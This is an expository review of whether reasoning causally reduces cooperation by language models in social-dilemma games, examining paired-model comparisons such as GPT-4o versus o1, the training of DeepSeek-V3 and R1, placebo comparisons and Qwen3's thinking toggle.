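# Isolating the Causal Effect of Reasoning on Language-Model Cooperation

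## The causal question and the games used to study it

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone does. Economists study these dilemmas with games that people play for points or money, and researchers now give the same games to large language models. Several report that models that reason in writing before answering cooperate less than models that answer directly. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had two OpenAI models play a game where each player can contribute to a shared pool. GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, which reasons first, contributed in 20 of 100.

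The gap is too large to be due to chance, since with 100 trials per model the sampling error on the difference is roughly nine percentage points either way. But GPT-4o and o1 are different models. OpenAI released them seven months apart, and o1 went through training that GPT-4o did not. Li and Shirado assume that models from one family share similar training data and architecture, because developers typically release them in close succession, but they allow that other differences may exist. If one of those differences made o1 less generous, o1 would have contributed less whether or not it reasoned. To show that reasoning caused the gap, a study has to vary the reasoning and hold everything else constant.

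A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. A checkpoint is one fixed set of trained model weights, so GPT-4o and o1 are two checkpoints. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a model takes the action that lowers its own payoff and benefits others. A confounder is anything other than reasoning that differs between the compared conditions and affects the cooperation rate.

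### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. If both cooperate, each receives R, and if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S, where T > R > P > S. In the version Li and Shirado used, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300.

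Keeping the points therefore pays 100 more whatever the partner does: 300 against 200 if the partner gives, 100 against 0 if the partner keeps. Game theorists call such an action a dominant strategy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, state the condition formally. Write uᵢ for the payoff of player i and a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the other players. Action a strictly dominates action a′ for player i if

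uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) for every possible a₋ᵢ.

Defection strictly dominates cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which produced the figures of 96 and 20. A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the others do, so the player doesn't need to predict their choices.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment e and contributes some amount cᵢ to a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by a factor α and divide it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing in. With C for the sum of all contributions, the payoff formula that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, use comes to

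πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + αC / N, where 1 < α < N.

A player who contributes one more point gets back only α/N of it, which is less than a full point because α is smaller than N, so a player always earns the most by contributing nothing. The group's total payoff, Ne + (α − 1)C, grows with every contribution because α is greater than 1, and is highest when everyone contributes all their points.

Li and Shirado's version has four players with 100 points each, and the pool doubles. A player who contributes 100 points adds 200 to the pool's payout, of which 50 come back to the giver and 50 go to each of the other three. The giver is down 50 points and the others are up 150 between them. The full set of outcomes for one player looks like this:

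| Other players who contribute | Earnings if the player contributes | Earnings if the player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping earns a player 50 points more than contributing in every row, but each of the four players earns 200 if everyone contributes and only 100 if nobody does. How tempting it is to keep depends on the game's parameters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents play with a multiplier of 1.6. When all seven share one pool, each contributed point returns about 0.23 points to its giver, compared with 0.5 in the four-player game. Their agents could also contribute any part of a 20-token endowment, whereas Li and Shirado's had to contribute all or nothing.

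*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures unilateral generosity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who can neither refuse the transfer nor punish the giver. The average share that a model gives away replaces the cooperation rate.

The dominance argument applies to a game played once. If the players expect to meet again, defecting now can lead the partner to stop cooperating later, so cooperation may be the self-interested choice. Li and Shirado collected single decisions but told the models that future interaction was uncertain, so a model that contributed may still have been acting in its own interest. De Melo and colleagues ran 20 rounds against the same scripted partner. When the number of rounds is finite, the textbook prediction is still defection in every round, although people often cooperate.

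### What reasoning changes in the system

The word "reasoning" covers two changes that come together in a model like o1. In reasoning at answer time, the model writes a trace before making a decision, and its weights do not change. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so a trace that tabulates the payoffs becomes part of the input for the model's choice. Reasoning training is the earlier process that taught the model to write such traces by changing its weights.

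Altered weights may produce different choices even when the model writes no trace. Researchers are still studying what the training alters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares reasoning models with base models, which have not had this training, and argues that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms that the base model already has. Distillation, which trains one model on the traces of another, appears to modify the mechanisms as well. Neither account gives a reason to expect the changes to affect only decisions with a visible trace.

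Experimenters can vary the amount of reasoning in several ways. The simplest is to compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same developer that the researcher treats as a near equivalent. This changes both the weights and the reasoning trace, while the other methods keep the weights fixed.

A thinking toggle is a setting that turns the trace on or off in a single checkpoint. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, is a clear example. With thinking on, the model writes its trace inside a marked block and then responds. With thinking off, the chat template places an empty block at the start of the model's turn, and the model goes straight to its response (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained the model to do this by further fine-tuning a checkpoint that had already gone through reinforcement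 learning for reasoning. The smaller Qwen3 models acquired both modes through fine-tuning and distillation from the larger ones. Turning thinking off therefore does not restore the model as it was before reasoning training.

Turning thinking mode off also does not always stop a model from reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares modes within single checkpoints, notes that the lowest setting of one Gemini model still sends the question through the reasoning system, with very little computation. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the ordinary answers models write with thinking off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Such inference was less common on multiple-choice questions and rarest on yes-or-no questions. A prisoner's dilemma that offers Option A or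 Option B should fall towards the lower end of that range, but experimenters have to read the answers to check. If visible reasoning appears in the off condition, comparing the two modes will probably understate the effect of reasoning.

A reasoning budget is a setting, such as an effort level or a token limit, that controls how much a model reasons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret the words "some" and "or", varies the budget from no thinking, through capped reasoning traces, to traces that end naturally under a safety cap of 8,192 tokens. When a trace is cut short, the model must answer from unfinished reasoning. Qwen3's developers say that they never trained their models to do this and that the ability emerged from training on both thinking and non-thinking modes.

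Prompted chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning produced by an instruction in the prompt. Li and Shirado used it on GPT-4o, which had to return a list of reasoning steps followed by a conclusion. The method leaves the non-reasoning model's weights unchanged, so reasoning training cannot explain any change in the cooperation rate. However, it does change the prompt and the answer format.

Researchers sometimes use these methods side by side because no single one is available for every model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the paired models GPT-4.1 and o3, turns thinking on and off in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and prompts Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step. The study labels all three comparisons "with and without reasoning", though they estimate different quantities.

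### Splitting the gap

A little notation shows how the quantities differ. Let Y(m, r) be the cooperation rate of checkpoint m with reasoning setting r. A comparison of an older non-reasoning model with a newer reasoning model measures the naive gap, Y(new, on) − Y(old, off). Subtracting and adding the rate of the new checkpoint with its reasoning turned off gives

Y(new, on) − Y(old, off) = [Y(new, on) − Y(new, off)] + [Y(new, off) − Y(old, off)].

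The bracket that compares reasoning "on" with reasoning "off" in the new checkpoint is the effect of reasoning at answer time. The bracket that compares the two checkpoints, both with reasoning off, is the combined effect of reasoning training and every other difference between the models. The naive gap is the sum of the two, so we cannot tell from the gap alone how much each contributes.

The following cooperation rates are invented. In all three cases the old model cooperates 90% of the time and the new one, with reasoning on, 30% of the time.

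| Invented case | Y(old, off) | Y(new, off) | Y(new, on) | Naive gap | Effect of reasoning at answer time | Effect of changing the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 30 | −60 | −55 | −5 |
| B | 90 | 35 | 30 | −60 | −5 | −55 |
| C | 90 | 15 | 30 | −60 | +15 | −75 |

An experimenter who sees only the 90 and the 30 cannot tell these cases apart. In case A, the trace causes nearly all of the drop, and switching it off would restore cooperation. In case B, switching it off would barely raise cooperation. In case C, reasoning makes the new model more cooperative, but the larger drop from the checkpoint change hides this. The missing middle number cannot be measured for o1, because o1 always reasons before it answers.

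Prompting the old model to reason does not supply the missing number either. It opens a different route between the same endpoints:

Y(new, on) − Y(old, off) = [Y(old, on) − Y(old, off)] + [Y(new, on) − Y(old, on)].

Suppose that in case B a step-by-step instruction lowered the old model's rate from 90% to 60%. Reasoning at answer time would then cost 30 points in the old checkpoint and 5 in the new one. Both figures would be correct. They answer questions about different weights, and a result for GPT-4o under prompting cannot stand in for the effect of the trace in o1. (The "on" of a prompt and the "on" of a trained model may also be different things, which is a further reason to keep the two estimates apart.)

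The checkpoint effect can itself be split, at least on paper. Let old* be the old checkpoint after reasoning training and nothing else. Then

Y(new, off) − Y(old, off) = [Y(old*, off) − Y(old, off)] + [Y(new, off) − Y(old*, off)].

The bracket with old* and old isolates the effect of reasoning training. The other bracket contains the changes unrelated to reasoning. To measure either, researchers must produce old*, which requires access to the model's weights and the means to train them. Turning thinking on or off in an existing reasoning model cannot replace this step, because the model has already had reasoning training in both settings.

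The naive gap has already misled researchers on a related question. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored models from 1 to 10 on advice restraint, which is how well a model avoids giving advice to someone who wants to be heard. Three reasoning models scored lower than chat models from the same developers: o3 was 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 was 1.92 below DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B was 2.74 below GLM-4-9B. The researchers first concluded from these gaps that reasoning reduces advice restraint. They then turned thinking on and off in each of 11 models. They withdrew their conclusion after finding that thinking significantly lowered the score in none of the models and significantly raised it in three, with a pooled effect of +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57).

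That is good evidence against a general effect of reasoning at answer time on advice restraint. It is weaker evidence about reasoning training, because a model that lost two points during that training would score equally low with thinking on or off. These results do not establish whether cooperation behaves like advice restraint, but they show that gaps between separate models can be large and consistent in direction even when comparing the same model with thinking on and off reveals no general loss.

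### The confounders and what each design does about them

Six confounders come up repeatedly in the cooperation studies: the base model, post-training, model size, release date, system prompt and sampling settings. Post-training here means all training after the base model except reasoning training. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to steer the model's behaviour. Several of these confounders can vary at once. When de Melo and colleagues compare Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, they state that the newer models also differ in training data, RLHF procedures, scale and safety tuning.

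Release date is a proxy for whatever a developer changed between models, and those changes can be very large. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' newer generations can reason before they answer, so a researcher who compared old models with new ones would conclude that reasoning lowers cooperation at OpenAI and raises it at Google. But part of OpenAI's decline came before reasoning was introduced, since the rate was already down to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, which is not a reasoning model.

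In the same data, Anthropic's smaller, cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning capability or generation did. It is therefore worth pairing models from the same developer, although the drift within OpenAI's and Google's model lines shows that this leaves much uncontrolled.

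The experimenter chooses the system prompt and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which governs how random the output is. Li and Shirado gave every model the same short system prompt and mostly kept each provider's default sampling settings, which may differ between providers. Affonso fixed the temperature at 1.0 for all models but allowed thinking models 16,384 tokens of output and the others 4,096. The broader setup of the game can matter at least as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's experiment but in 8.3% of decisions across Affonso's cooperation games. The games in the two studies differed in payoffs, opponents, number of rounds and wording.

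The designs deal with the six confounders as follows.

| Confounder | Paired models | Thinking toggle | Reasoning budget | Prompted chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same only if both models descend from one base | Same | Same | Same |
| Post-training | Usually differs | Same | Same | Same |
| Size | Often unknown for closed models | Same | Same | Same |
| Release date | Usually differs | Same | Same | Same |
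| System prompt | Same if the experimenter keeps it so | Same if the experimenter keeps it so | Same if the experimenter keeps it so | The added instruction changes the overall prompt |
| Sampling settings | Defaults may differ by model | Need checking in both modes | Need checking at each level | Same if the experimenter keeps them so |

Pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models vary widely in how well they isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study of reasoning traces, compares QwQ-32B with an instruction-tuned model built on the same Qwen-2.5-32B base. Differences in their behavior therefore can't be due to the base model or its size, but they could still be due to post-training. Outsiders can't confirm that GPT-4o and o1 share a base model or size.

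The toggle removes the most confounds, but it can't measure the effect of reasoning training. It also needs a model that cooperates often enough without reasoning for a drop to be visible. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defect in single-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, and this floor effect would hide any further fall in cooperation. A reasoning budget has the same advantages as the toggle, but it often can't turn reasoning off completely, in which case it only compares more reasoning with less. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* points out that providers spend different amounts of reasoning per call, so a difference between two developers' toggle effects may reflect how long each model reasoned, even when the settings are the same.

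Some experiments vary the game as well as the reasoning, to test whether the effect of reasoning depends on the incentives. For example, they may add a game in which cooperation is the dominant strategy, where a model that reasons its way to the highest payoff should cooperate more. Varying the game does not remove any of the confounders in the table.

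## Comparing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts

Li and Shirado compared GPT-4o with o1 as part of a test of five model families. Two of the families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, are single models whose thinking can be turned on or off. The other three are pairs of separate models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

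### Three pairs in three games

Every model played every game 100 times. The table shows the non-reasoning model's result before each arrow and the reasoning model's result after it.

| Pair | Dictator game: mean points given, out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperative choices, out of 100 | Public goods game: contributions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
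| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all nine comparisons, and eight of the differences are significant at the 0.1% level. The exception is DeepSeek's prisoner's dilemma, where V3 cooperated only three times, so R1's cooperation rate could not be much lower.

The dictator game results do not fit well with Li and Shirado's description of the pattern as "calculated greed". A player who cared only about its own points would give nothing, but o1 did so in only 16 of 100 trials. Its mean of 42.0 and standard deviation of 18.3 are what we would expect if it split the points equally in the other 84. Yet o1 defected in 84 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. R1 gave away about 28 points with little variation, but it never contributed to the public good. These models did not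 take as much as they could in every game. They may have been reacting to something that the dictator game lacks, such as the risk that another player will keep the points while they give theirs away.

Results were less consistent in the punishment games, in which a player pays to penalise someone who has behaved unfairly. o1 and Flash Thinking punished less than their counterparts in all three games, while R1 punished less than V3 in one game and more in the other two.

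The order of the options may have inflated some of the baselines. The choice to cooperate or to punish was always Option A, which was listed first. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of the 400 trials that offered the two options. Some of its apparent generosity may therefore be a tendency to choose the first option, which a reasoning trace could weaken without changing how the model treats its partner. GPT-4o had no such general tendency, since it picked Option A in only 13 of 100 trials of one punishment game. In the dictator game, models answer with a number, so the drop from 47.3 to 29.7 points for the Gemini pair does not depend on the order of options. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

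A hundred trials per model are enough to estimate that model's behaviour well, but a claim about reasoning in general rests on a sample of three pairs. If unrelated differences between models were equally likely to raise or lower cooperation, all three pairs would show a decrease one time in eight. The large drops in the OpenAI and Google pairs make coincidence less plausible than that figure suggests. But the shared direction does not identify the cause, because all three reasoning models write a trace and have also had reasoning training, and either could lower cooperation.

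Li and Shirado suggest that developers train and evaluate reasoning models on tasks that resemble competitions, such as board games and exams, and that the models may carry a competitive tendency into games where everyone could gain. If so, training has put this tendency in the weights, and a reasoning model might defect even without writing a trace. The paired comparison would look the same whether the training or the trace caused the defection.

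### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

In a further experiment, Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran 100 games with each of the five possible combinations of GPT-4o and o1. They showed the agents everyone's earlier choices and earnings but did not tell them in advance that the game would repeat.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These totals appear to count only gains beyond the players' endowments. Each contribution increases the group's total by 100 points, so four players can gain at most 4,000 in ten rounds. If so, 3,932 points correspond to a cooperation rate of 98% and 740 points to 18.5%, close to the 20% that Li and Shirado report for groups made up only of o1. Because earnings follow directly from cooperation rates, they show how much a group loses when cooperation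 is low but add no separate evidence about what lowered it.

In mixed groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o's contributions fell over the rounds, and they fell faster when more of its partners were o1. o1 contributed slightly more when grouped with GPT-4o. In the early rounds, o1 earned more than its partners because it benefited from contributions that it did not match.

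GPT-4o has the same weights in every group, so we can attribute the faster decline to the presence of o1. However, any partner that rarely contributes might have had the same effect. A control group in which scripted players replaced o1 and contributed 20% of the time would show whether GPT-4o was responding to anything besides the low contributions. The experiment shows that one uncooperative model can reduce another's cooperation but, like the single-round games, it doesn't show why o1 is uncooperative.

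### The training of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Li and Shirado infer from release dates that the two models in each pair share training data and architecture. OpenAI and Google have not published enough about their models' training for outsiders to check this, but DeepSeek has described the training of both V3 and R1 in some detail. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month.

The assumption holds for the base model, since V3 and R1 both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base. This model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning traces, DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A difference in cooperation between V3 and R1 therefore cannot come from the architecture, the number of parameters or the text used in this first phase of training.

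After that the histories separate. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the outline in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describe the following steps:

1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, using problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The result was an intermediate model, R1-Zero, that reasons well but writes traces that are hard to read and sometimes mix languages.
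2. It collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style, some of them from R1-Zero, and fine-tuned a model on them.
3. It ran a further round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping the trace in one language.
4. It went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other kinds.
5. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning problems with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

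The reinforcement learning works by comparing answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and a set of rules gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, mainly for being correct. The algorithm then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

and adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive Aᵢ become more likely. For reasoning problems, nothing in the reward refers to another person's interests. If this training makes a model less cooperative, it does so as a side effect.

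The last step is different because it includes rewards for helpfulness and safety, which have nothing to do with learning to reason. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness, and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness score applies only to the text after the trace, while the safety score covers the trace as well. These rewards could plausibly make a model more or less generous to a partner. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 training steps, but we can't tell from that how much they changed the model's choices.

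V3 also went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, and its fine-tuning drew on R1. According to the review *DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million synthetic examples. Models derived from internal versions of R1 generated the reasoning examples, and an older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated the rest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this as distillation. The aim was to train V3 to check and reflect on its work as an R1-series model does, while keeping control over the length and style of its answers.

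V3 learned from the output of a reasoning model before its release, so it had some reasoning training, though less than R1. The two models also differ in whether they write a reasoning trace and in how DeepSeek trained them on human preferences. Identifying which of these three differences reduced contributions from 23 to 0 would require a comparison that separates them.

V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, against 95 for GPT-4o and 96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the preprint of their paper, Li and Shirado suggest that DeepSeek may have used different training data or put less weight on prosocial values. V3 may also cooperate less because of reasoning habits it acquired through distillation from R1. Testing this would require a version of V3 trained without the distillation, which none of the cooperation studies has.

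We also cannot assume that V3 answered without reasoning. Li and Shirado let the models reply in plain text, so a non-reasoning model could weigh the payoffs in its reply before choosing. When a reply contained more than the option's name, they used GPT-4o to extract the choice. GPT-4o probably did little reasoning in its own replies, since it took 1.85 seconds per response on average, compared with 25.89 seconds for o1. They report no times for V3, but their data are public, so someone could count how often V3 reasoned in its replies.

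DeepSeek's openness would allow better comparisons than the one between V3 and R1. R1-Zero had reasoning training but none of the later training on helpfulness and safety, so comparing it with R1 would give a first idea of whether those later stages affect cooperation. Because R1's weights are public, an experimenter could also insert an empty reasoning block before its answer, as Qwen3's template does when thinking is off. That would approximate R1's cooperation rate without its reasoning trace, which the comparison with V3 lacks. However, R1's published training does not prepare it to answer from an empty block, so it might behave erratically.

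### Conflicting results for the same pair

Affonso also tested V3 and R1 but found the opposite difference, with R1 cooperating 36.6% of the time and V3 31.0%. These rates are averages over four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games and three other dilemmas about shared costs or resources.

The two studies may not have used the same models. Li and Shirado accessed V3 through the hosting company Together AI and do not name a release, but the same figures for V3 and R1 already appear in their February 2025 preprint. DeepSeek released a revised V3 in March 2025, so they must have used the original version from December 2024. Affonso's April 2026 paper lists the models only as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which he accessed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. By then DeepSeek had released more than one checkpoint under each name.

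The games also differed. Li and Shirado's models made one decision with no history. In Affonso's experiment, most games lasted ten rounds, the prompt stated the number of rounds, and the players saw all earlier moves. The cheaper models, including both DeepSeek models, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. This design can separate a model's response to cooperation from its response to defection.

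| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado: contributions in one public goods decision | 23% | 0% |
| Li and Shirado: cooperation in one prisoner's dilemma decision | 3% | 0% |
| Affonso: cooperation across ten games | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Affonso: cooperation after the opponent cooperated | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| Affonso: cooperation after the opponent defected | 8.8% | 22.8% |

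R1's average was higher because it cooperated more than twice as often as V3 with opponents who had just defected. It cooperated slightly less often than V3 with opponents who had just cooperated. Neither situation arises in a game with a single decision, so both studies could be right about the models they tested. R1 may be less willing than V3 to cooperate with a stranger but more forgiving in later rounds, or simply less responsive to what its opponent does.

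That cannot be the full explanation, though. Affonso describes R1's cooperation as flat and mid-range across all ten rounds, including the first, when there is no history to respond to, whereas R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's experiment. Another difference in the setup, or a change of checkpoint, must account for part of the disagreement.

The difference of 5.6 points is also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. A 95% interval calculated from the published means and standard deviations runs from about 1 to 10 points, and that assumes every match is independent. R1 also faced more cooperative opponents than V3 did. Its opponents' previous moves were cooperative 53% of the time, compared with 46% for V3's. If both models had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, the response rates in the table imply that R1 would have cooperated 36.8% of the time and V3 31.8%,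 a gap of 5 points. The same calculation with each model's actual opponents gives a gap of 7.7 points, so equalizing the opponents removes more than a third of it. R1 may have caused some of the difference in opponents' cooperation itself, since a forgiving player can bring a tit-for-tat opponent back to cooperation.

It is unclear from the paper's counts whether the two models met the same mix of opponents. Affonso gives a total of 51,906 trials, which matches the sum of the numbers listed for the 25 models. But he also describes two parts of the experiment with 54,560 and about 3,300 trials, or nearly 58,000 together. The first part supposedly ran every combination of game and opponent five times, yet the table lists 4,532 trials for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2,016 for V3 and 1,794 for R1, possibly because each match between two models counts towards only one of them. If so, each model's average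 covers a different set of opponents, which would distort a comparison this close.

A third study found a result in the same direction as Affonso's but measured something else. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced GovSim, an experiment in which a group of agents draws on a common resource and has to keep it from running out. They then added three models that they class as reasoning models: R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and Microsoft's Phi-4. All three did better than their baseline counterparts but used more computing power. More generally, models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

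Doing well in GovSim takes both restraint and planning. An agent that exhausts the resource loses its own future income, so a selfish agent that thinks ahead has a reason to hold back. In a single public goods decision, thinking ahead gives no such reason unless the player expects to meet the group again. Better results in GovSim are therefore compatible with R1 being less generous than V3, but they count against the broader claim that reasoning models are bad for groups, which Li and Shirado's ten-round games might seem to support.

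DeepSeek made its distilled models by training smaller existing models on R1's output, so a distilled model and its original counterpart can share a base and a size. Comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training than comparing V3 with R1. But the distilled model also writes a reasoning trace when it plays, so this comparison still can't separate the effect of the training from that of the trace.

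### How much cooperation changes without any change in reasoning

A placebo test can help interpret a gap in cooperation between paired models. It compares two models from the same developer when neither reasons before answering. Any difference between them must come from something other than a reasoning trace, and its size indicates how large the gap between a reasoning and a non-reasoning model must be to suggest that reasoning has an effect.

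Affonso's data allow such a test, although he did not set out to run one. The models in the table below are all from the part of his experiment in which the cheaper models played each other. The margins are 95% intervals calculated from his means, standard deviations and numbers of trials.

| Comparison | Does reasoning change? | Cooperation rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 31.0% → 36.6% | +5.6 (± 4.6) |
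| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 50.3% → 38.5% | −11.8 (± 4.8) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini → GPT-4.1 Nano | No, but the model is smaller | 38.5% → 15.1% | −23.4 (± 4.1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash | No, if thinking was off in 2.5 Flash | 8.3% → 28.5% | +20.2 (± 2.6) |

The best placebo comparison in Affonso's games is between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, small OpenAI models from successive releases, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated almost 12 points less than GPT-4o Mini, about twice the 5.6-point gap between V3 and R1. Since an ordinary update can change cooperation by that much in these games, the gap between V3 and R1 does not show that reasoning made R1 more cooperative.

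The Gemini comparison is less certain because it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had thinking turned off. Affonso marks it as a non-thinking model and lists a thinking version separately, but he also marks GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro as non-thinking, and all three reason by default. If thinking was off, the update raised cooperation by 20 points without a reasoning trace. If it was on, the comparison is another pair in which the newer, reasoning model is more cooperative, and it cannot serve as a placebo.

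Affonso presents three comparisons between standard and thinking variants. Only the DeepSeek comparison, between V3 and R1, uses separately trained models. The other two each turn thinking on and off within what he lists as the same model. The DeepSeek pair shows the largest difference in cooperation, as we would expect if much of that difference came from training, but three comparisons are too few to establish this.

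The placebo test is less informative about Li and Shirado's results, because drops of 76 to 98 points at OpenAI and Google are far larger than any difference in the table. However, their games had one round and two options, and most models chose nearly the same way every time, so a modest change in a model's leanings could move the rate from one extreme to the other. In the same experiment, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 public goods games and cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while V3, also a non-reasoning model, did so in 23 and 3. These gaps of 73 and 92 points are about as large as those between GPT-4o and o1.

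GPT-4o and V3 come from different developers, so comparing them is a stricter placebo test than comparing two models from one family. Li and Shirado did not test two non-reasoning models from the same developer. Running GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini through their public goods game would take a few hundred short calls and would show how much cooperation in that game changes between ordinary releases. If both models contributed nearly every time, the drop from GPT-4o to o1 would be much harder to attribute to routine changes in training. This result still wouldn't show whether the reasoning trace or the reasoning training caused the drop.

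### Comparisons across developers

Some studies even compare models from different developers. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which it describes as having high reasoning capability, with Meta's Llama3-8B, which it describes as more intuitive and stronger at following instructions. In its public goods game, players must contribute to a project for some time before it returns anything. The Qwen agents drifted towards free-riding and the project stalled, while the Llama agents kept contributing until the project became profitable. The study concludes that highly rational agents can fail in dilemmas like this.

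Comparing Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3-8B is the weakest form of the paired comparison, because the models have different bases, training data and post-training, and any of these could explain why one group kept paying and the other did not. Neither is a reasoning model, so "high reasoning capability" refers to general ability, and the comparison does not vary the reasoning trace or reasoning training.

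## Turning thinking on and off in a single model

A hybrid model can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same weights. Comparing the two modes therefore measures the effect of reasoning at answer time, Y(new, on) − Y(new, off), which comparing two separate models cannot isolate.

### How the switch works

Qwen3 got its two modes from a fine-tuning stage that Alibaba calls "thinking mode fusion". According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, thinking examples have the flag /think in the user message or system prompt and a thinking trace in the response. Non-thinking examples have the flag /no_think instead, and their responses contain an empty thinking block. Some thinking examples omit the flag, which makes thinking the default.

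Users can turn thinking off by writing /no_think in a message or by changing a setting in the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The setting makes the template insert the empty block before the model writes anything. The setting is better for an experiment because it leaves the wording of the game unchanged and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

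*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions, compared the formatted inputs for the two Qwen3 modes. Across 541 test prompts and four sizes of Qwen3, the user's message was the same in both modes and began at the same position. The inputs differed only in the empty block and the white space after it.

However, the model learned what that empty block means during fusion, when it was trained on one set of responses after an empty block and another after a trace. The two sets may have differed in tone as well as in reasoning. If the non-thinking examples were friendlier, an empty block could make the model more generous, and the comparison between modes would include the effect of that style as well as the effect of the trace. An experimenter could test this by filling the block with a short text unrelated to the game. If the model then cooperates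 as often as it does with an empty block, the content of its usual trace explains the difference between the two modes.

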